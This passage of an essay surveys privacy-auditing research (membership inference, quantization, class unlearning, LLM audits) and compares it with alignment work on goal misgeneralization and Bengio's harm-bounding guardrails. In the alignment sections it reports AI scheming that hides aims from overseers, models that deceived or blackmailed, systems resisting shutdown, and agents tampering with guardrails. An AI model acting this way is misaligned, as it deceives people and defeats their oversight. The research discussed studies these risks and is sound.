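where n is the number of training records. With 101 equally likely values C is 10, and 10,000 records guarantee a security of 0.95. But the requirement grows quickly with the detail in each record. Twenty yes-or-no questions, with every combination of answers equally likely, allow about a million different records, and the same guarantee then takes about 105 million patients. For retinal photographs the bound is useless, though it does give a reason to make data coarser before training.

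These results assume that the records are independent draws from one distribution, which fails if the clinic scans both eyes of each patient and treats the scans as separate records. They also assume that the order of the records doesn't matter. A more serious restriction is that they measure the security of the training procedure, averaged over the datasets it might have received, so the clinic cannot get such a figure for the one network it is about to sell. The best conceivable attack on a fixed network has the patient list built in and is always right, so its accuracy is not a useful measure of that network's security.

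An average can also hide the risk to individuals. If an attacker could always recognise 1 per cent of the records and learn nothing about the rest, Δ would be 0.01 and the security 0.99, even though the 1 per cent would have no protection. These would probably be the patients with the most unusual eyes, since the same paper notes that models tend to memorise outliers. Differential privacy adds randomness to training so that no single record can change the result much. It protects such patients better but often reduces accuracy. It also implies a minimum level of membership inference security, though not the reverse.

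### Compressed models

Nobody can calculate Δ directly for a large network. In *An Indicator of Membership Inference Security in Post-Training Quantized Models* (2025), Aubinais, Formont and colleagues, including Piantanida, found a substitute that needs less computation for models quantized after training. Quantization stores a network's parameters at lower precision, for instance with 4 bits each instead of 32. This discards information, which might include traces of the training data.

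Rounding leaves a finite number of possible settings for the whole network. The indicator compares the setting that has the lowest average loss with each of its rivals:

r = ½ × the smallest value of (average gap in loss)² / (variance of the difference in loss).

Suppose the best setting beats another by 0.1 on average, and the difference varies between records with a standard deviation of 0.5. The value for that pair is ½ × 0.1²/0.5² = 0.02. If every other setting gives a larger value when compared with the best, r is 0.02. When r is high, the best setting is clearly better than the rest, so training will end there whichever patients are in the data, and the result reveals little about any of them. Under several technical assumptions, Aubinais and colleagues proved that the best attack's advantage shrinks at least roughly as fast as e^(−rn) as the number of records n grows.

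The estimate of r uses only the settings that the network passes through during training, because there are too many possible settings to check them all. This could miss the closest rival and make a model look safer than it is, though in the experiments the settings with low loss dominated the result.

On synthetic data, they compared the indicator with a direct estimate of security, which they obtained by training a second network to act as the attacker. The two measures' rankings of quantization methods had an average correlation of 0.86. The indicator's ranking stabilized after about 15 training runs, compared with about 150 for the direct estimate. They then adapted 20 copies of Qwen2.5, a language model with half a billion parameters, to drug-discovery data. Versions with a higher r were harder to attack, including with LiRA, one of the strongest known attacks.

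Quantization worked only partly as hoped. On tasks that involved predicting the properties of molecules, no method tested both preserved performance and improved privacy. Storing parameters at 2 bits or more preserved performance but did not improve privacy. Storing them at 1.58 bits, where each parameter is −1, 0 or 1, improved privacy but reduced performance by about 10 per cent.

The indicator is good for ranking, so a company could use it to choose between two ways of compressing a model, but it does not certify either one. The theorem covers every attack only in the limit of large datasets. At realistic sizes, the evidence comes from known attacks, the kind of evidence described as insufficient in the 2023 paper.

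### A forgotten class that comes back

The same issue arises when a company has to remove something from a trained model. In class unlearning, the developer alters a classifier so that it no longer recognises a chosen class, and usually checks the result by measuring accuracy on that class. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) shows why low accuracy is not enough to establish that the class has been removed. A classifier has a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final layer, which turns those numbers into a label. An unlearning method may change mainly the final layer and leave the extractor almost as it was.

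Their audit tries to bring the forgotten class back without training on any real images. The auditor feeds random lists of numbers into the final layer and groups them by the label they receive. In each group, the auditor keeps the lists with the most confident predictions under their original label and relabels the least confident ones as the forgotten class. These low-confidence lists tend to lie near the boundaries between classes, where traces of the forgotten class might remain. The auditor then retrains only the final layer on this artificial data and tests the model on real images. If the retrained model recognises the forgotten class, the extractor must still have been producing features that distinguish it.

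That alone does not prove that the model kept anything from the deleted data. A network never trained on dogs may have learned enough from cats and horses to learn dogs quickly. Dehghani and colleagues therefore ran the same audit on a network retrained without the class and counted only the recovery beyond what that network achieved. Across three image datasets and three network designs, several leading unlearning methods left the class substantially recoverable, some more so than the retrained network. Dehghani and colleagues do not claim that the audit reconstructs any training image.

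They also prove that the relearning step must help, at least at first, under a condition that is roughly this: the average of the artificial examples points in a similar direction to the average of the real forgotten class. The auditor cannot check this in advance because they have no real examples to compare with the artificial ones. A successful recovery is strong evidence that the class was still there, but a failed one shows only that this particular attack failed, so passing the audit does not certify a model by the standard of the 2023 paper.

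### From bounds to procedures

In that 2023 paper, Aubinais and colleagues described control over the best possible attack as a way to "audit" a model's privacy. The Mitacs project had also promised methods for "auditing privacy risks of AI algorithms". Piantanida and his co-authors use the word more broadly in *Auditing Is Not Evaluating*, a 2026 position paper on large language models whose abstract appears on his Mila profile. They argue that existing tests do not meet the needs of an audit and that reusing them can mislead. For example, tests whose prompts never change can overstate a model's robustness.

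The paper makes four demands on the evidence from an audit. Suppose that a hospital wants to audit a chatbot that answers patients' questions about eye disease. The evidence must be:

- **Dynamic.** The auditor asks follow-up questions and adapts to the answers, as patients do.
- **Context-sensitive.** The tests reflect this hospital's patients and the decisions that depend on the answers.
- **Budget-aware.** Each conversation costs money and expert time, so the auditor has to choose which ones to run.
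- **Reliable.** The conclusion should not depend on a lucky sample or a careless judge.

To put these into practice, the paper proposes a framework with four components: Auditing Scope, Interactor, Evaluator and Output. Judging by their names, these seem to cover what to test, how to converse with the system, how to judge its answers and what to report.

*Corrupting Ties*, another paper on the Mila list, suggests why context matters. It studies groups of language models that exchange answers before deciding. The experimenters replaced some answers with biased ones, which had the greatest effect when the models were arranged in a chain. In star-shaped groups, corrupting the central model did more harm than corrupting one at the edge. An auditor who tested each model separately would have missed these differences.

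The abstract promises "actionable, evidence-based procedures" but gives no error rate, sample size or bound. If the auditor of the hospital's chatbot samples 300 independent conversations from real use and finds no harmful answer, standard statistics give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 conversations are harmful. If the auditor samples only 30 and again finds none, the limit rises to almost 1 in 10. In his earlier work, Piantanida sought bounds of this kind.

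The demand for dynamic evidence makes this much harder. An auditor who adapts every question to the last answer will probably find more harmful replies, but the share of harmful replies no longer estimates what ordinary patients face. The auditor can run one test to look for failures and another to measure their rate, but both have to come out of the same budget. The Evaluator, which judges the answers, adds another source of error. If it misses half of the harmful ones, 300 conversations with none flagged only support an upper limit of about 2 in 100.

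*Auditing the Audit* lists five faults of this kind, including text-matching rules that misread a model's answer and prompt edits that change nothing. It also checked five safety benchmarks on two models and confirmed no result in any of the ten combinations. The experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* (2025) thought that the quality of an audit also depends greatly on who carries it out. Yet according to *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of AI audits, most audits lack an independent external auditor, and over half of the documents do not specify the auditor's role. Better statistics would not fix that, so the position paper is right to address procedure.

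Audits can follow a procedure and still offer guarantees. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) treat an audit as a statistical problem. The auditor sets a limit on the risk that a system violates a requirement, such as fairness or safety, and keeps checking that the risk stays within that limit as the system changes. *Auditing Is Not Evaluating* calls for reliable evidence, but its abstract doesn't specify how reliable. According to his profile, Piantanida also studies how to audit AI systems with limited testing budgets. A result such as the smallest number of conversations that can support a given claim would give the audits guarantees closer to those in his earlier theorems.

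## How this compares with alignment research

Mila lists "AI Safety" among Piantanida's research topics, but neither his profile there nor his personal site mentions loss of control or existential risk. The word "alignment" appears once on the profile, in the abstract of a paper on class relearning, where it refers to a mathematical condition. The comparison below is therefore an outsider's, and he might not accept it.

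### The IVADO group

IVADO, a Montréal consortium for AI research, has an "AI Safety and Alignment" research group led by Yoshua Bengio, Chris Pal and Dhanya Sridhar, according to its *Forum des Regroupements de recherche IAR3* (2024). IVADO's *Accelerating Safe AI* does not list Piantanida among the group's researchers, but this is weak evidence about his views. His absence may simply reflect his affiliation, since nobody on the list comes from ÉTS, where his laboratory is. However, he is also an adjunct professor at McGill, which does have members in the group.

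Some of the group's questions would fit in Piantanida's own slides. It asks whether one can estimate the risk that a query will lead a model to a wrong answer, so that the system can reject the query. In one project, it seeks statistical guarantees for the reasoning of language models. In another, under David Krueger, it tries to replicate AI "scheming", in which a system hides its real aims from the people who oversee it. Nothing in Piantanida's record resembles Krueger's project. According to Krueger's profile at MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, he works to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, though his fields also include robustness.

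### A competent agent with the wrong goal

The rejection rule in the retinal clinic assumes each scan has a right answer, the network's errors tend to come with uncertainty, and a doctor can take over. Alignment researchers worry about systems where these assumptions fail, because a system may predict the world well and still pursue an aim its designers never intended.

The usual example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021). They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end. When they moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran competently to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. Apparently it had learned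 to go right. Going right had always led to the coin in training, so the agent could not learn the difference from the reward.

They call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. By their definition, a failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little reward in the new setting and its path is more probable for something pursuing a goal than for a mechanism without one.

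In another of their experiments, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training had left open whether the goal was lines or yellow objects, so whether the agent made an error depends on which the designers wanted, whereas a diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy is right or wrong regardless of what anybody wanted.

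The CoinRun result is easy to overstate. An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59 per cent of levels, against 55.5 per cent for a baseline. The problem was easy to fix in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20 per cent of the level was enough. But both fixes require designers to already know which goals the training fails to distinguish.

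### Rejection rules on the CoinRun agent

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether deferral would have helped. Whenever a score crossed a threshold, the CoinRun agent handed the next move to an expert agent, which had trained on levels with randomly placed coins. One rule used the agent's highest action probability as the score, much as the clinic uses confidence, and another used entropy. The researchers ran each rule on 1,000 levels.

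Asking for help always improved the results, but the agent asked mostly when it reached the wall at the far right and rarely when it met a coin halfway. This makes sense, since an agent that has learned to run right would not be uncertain at a coin. Asking equally often but at random moments worked significantly better than any rule based on the action probabilities. An anomaly detector that used the agent's internal features did only about as well as asking at random.

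To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers on the test levels, which a real developer could rarely do. The helper given the screen image asked for help 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper given only the agent's internal features asked 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin and 13.4 per cent without it. The agent's features apparently did not represent the coin, much as the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks had not learned what distinguishes dogs.

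DOCTOR would probably do no better here, since its score also measures how concentrated the probabilities are. This result comes from one game and one training algorithm, but it is fairly direct evidence against tools like Piantanida's carrying over to detecting wrong goals.

Language models raise the same difficulty. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) discusses recent reports of models that deceived, threatened or blackmailed. It rejects the common view that such behaviour reveals a malign agent, and argues that the models absorb statistical patterns from what humans have recorded rather than reasoning morally.

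A detector of wrong predictions would work poorly on either view, because a threat can be an excellent prediction of what a person would write in that situation, and a model can produce it with high confidence. If the behaviour comes from patterns in the training text, checking for unfamiliar inputs is unlikely to help much either, because the situation may closely resemble that text.

### How broad AI safety is

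Piantanida's work counts as AI safety under two influential research agendas, both of which include problems like his alongside alignment problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and colleagues published in 2016, lists both robustness to changed data and reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, includes anomaly detection under monitoring and covers alignment under a separate heading.

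Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, make a broader case from a review of 383 papers, which they sorted into eight types of risk. The largest group concerns noise and outliers, and one of its most cited papers introduced the top-probability baseline that DOCTOR and Igeood later tried to beat. Their categories also cover privacy violations and machine unlearning. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", includes work on agents that resist correction and the few papers on existential risk.

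They fear that equating AI safety with existential risk shuts out researchers with other motives, misleads the public, and turns people who doubt such risks against safety measures in general. They don't ask for less work on existential risk.

Their argument is more convincing than their count of papers. They searched for machine-learning papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". "Robust" alone will bring in many papers on noisy data, although they kept only papers that gave safety as a motive. The search, which ended in November 2023, covered few preprints and left out the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two websites where alignment researchers publish much of their work. The small share of alignment papers is therefore partly a result of where they looked.

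They found that only about 10 per cent of the papers offered theoretical algorithms with proofs, often without experiments, while the tested algorithms frequently lacked guarantees. Piantanida's group compares fairly well here because it usually supplies both a theorem and a benchmark, though the theorem is sometimes too loose to be useful.

Alignment researchers who want a separate field argue partly that the failures they study could be more severe. According to Langosco and colleagues, a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent agent only causes accidents. A highly advanced system might also deceive its operators or stop them from shutting it down. Deferral would then fail, because handing a case to a doctor works only if the doctor can overrule the machine.

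*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) instead starts from the neglect of existential risk, noting in its preface that no technical research agenda known to its authors had explicitly discussed such risk from AI at length. It concedes that it neglects many other safety issues, and it does not try to show that existential safety is an overriding priority. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh could accept most of this, since it separates existential safety from other safety work without denying that the other work is also about safety.

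Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) raise a more technical objection in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, pointing out that good calibration does not prevent deception. A language model learns to predict what people write, and people lie or make mistakes. If 30 per cent of the people who answer a question give the same false answer, a model that gives this answer a probability of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated about the text, but the answer is still false. Telling the model to make only true statements doesn't solve this, because people who receive that instruction also say false things.

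Piantanida claimed only that models that can detect their own errors are more useful, so he and Bengio do not contradict each other. The broad use of "AI safety" seems harmless as long as nobody treats a good error detector as evidence that a system has the right goals. CoinRun shows that a system can easily have one without the other.

### Bounding harm instead of error

Bengio's own proposal is the alignment research closest to Piantanida's approach. He and his colleagues want to build a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals and only answer questions. One part would generate theories that explain the observed data, and another would use those theories to calculate the probability that a given answer is true.

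The Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and blocking the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. It could also pass ambiguous cases to humans. The clinic's rejection rule works the same way, except that it uses the probability of error rather than harm. The guardrail's score, however, comes from a separate system, so it doesn't rely on the agent's own uncertainty, which the CoinRun agent lacked when it mattered.

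Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derived the bound that such a guardrail might use. They want an upper limit on the probability of harm under the true theory of the world, which is unknown. They weight each candidate theory by how plausible it was before any data and how well it fits the data. Averaging the theories' predictions could be dangerous, because the correct theory may be in the minority. They therefore multiply each theory's weight by the probability of harm it predicts, and use the prediction of the theory with the largest product.

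An example with invented numbers shows how this works:

| Theory | Weight | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

Theory B has the largest product, so the guardrail uses 0.20, about twice the weighted average of 0.102. This is a valid upper limit on the risk if A or B is true, but if C is true, the real risk is 0.90.

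Bengio and colleagues proved that such failures eventually stop as data accumulate, because the true theory ends up with the largest weight. From then on, a theory that predicts less harm than the true one also has a smaller weight, so its product of weight and predicted harm cannot be the largest. But the theorem gives no figure for how much data this takes, and until then a guardrail could approve the action in the example, whose real risk is 90 per cent.

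The proof assumes that one can list the candidate theories, that the true one is on the list with a weight above zero, and that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. Another version covers data that are not independent. If the true theory is missing from the list, the weights settle on the theories closest to it in KL divergence, and the bound may not hold for the real world.

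Conformal prediction does not require a list of candidates. Bengio and colleagues avoid the limit that Barber proved, but only by assuming that the truth is on their list. That assumption might be believable for retinal scans, but it is much harder to believe for everything an AI agent could affect.

Harm is also harder to define and to check than a wrong label. The clinic can use later diagnoses to count the network's mistakes, but nobody can collect a large sample of catastrophes to test a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues treat harm as a yes-or-no event and leave constructing data about it to future work. They also consider an agent that tampers with the guardrail by steering towards situations where harm occurs but the system records none. A retinal network cannot do this. Partly for this reason, the 2025 proposal requires a guardrail at least as capable as the AI it guards, and it leaves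 open whether even that would be enough against an agent that hides its goals.

There is also a computational gap, because nobody can calculate the weights of all theories exactly. A neural network would approximate them instead. Bengio and colleagues expect its estimates to approach the correct probabilities as computing power grows, whereas they cite evidence that current systems become more prone to deception with more computing power. With finite resources, though, the network may miss a theory altogether, possibly the one that predicts the harm.

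For smaller errors, they suggest putting confidence intervals around the estimated probability of harm and using a more cautious threshold when the estimate is uncertain. For such methods they cite an introduction to conformal prediction, a subject Piantanida covered in his 2024 talk. In a passage on choosing informative experiments, they also cite a paper by Colombo, Piantanida and Clavel, one of seven they list on estimating mutual information with neural networks.
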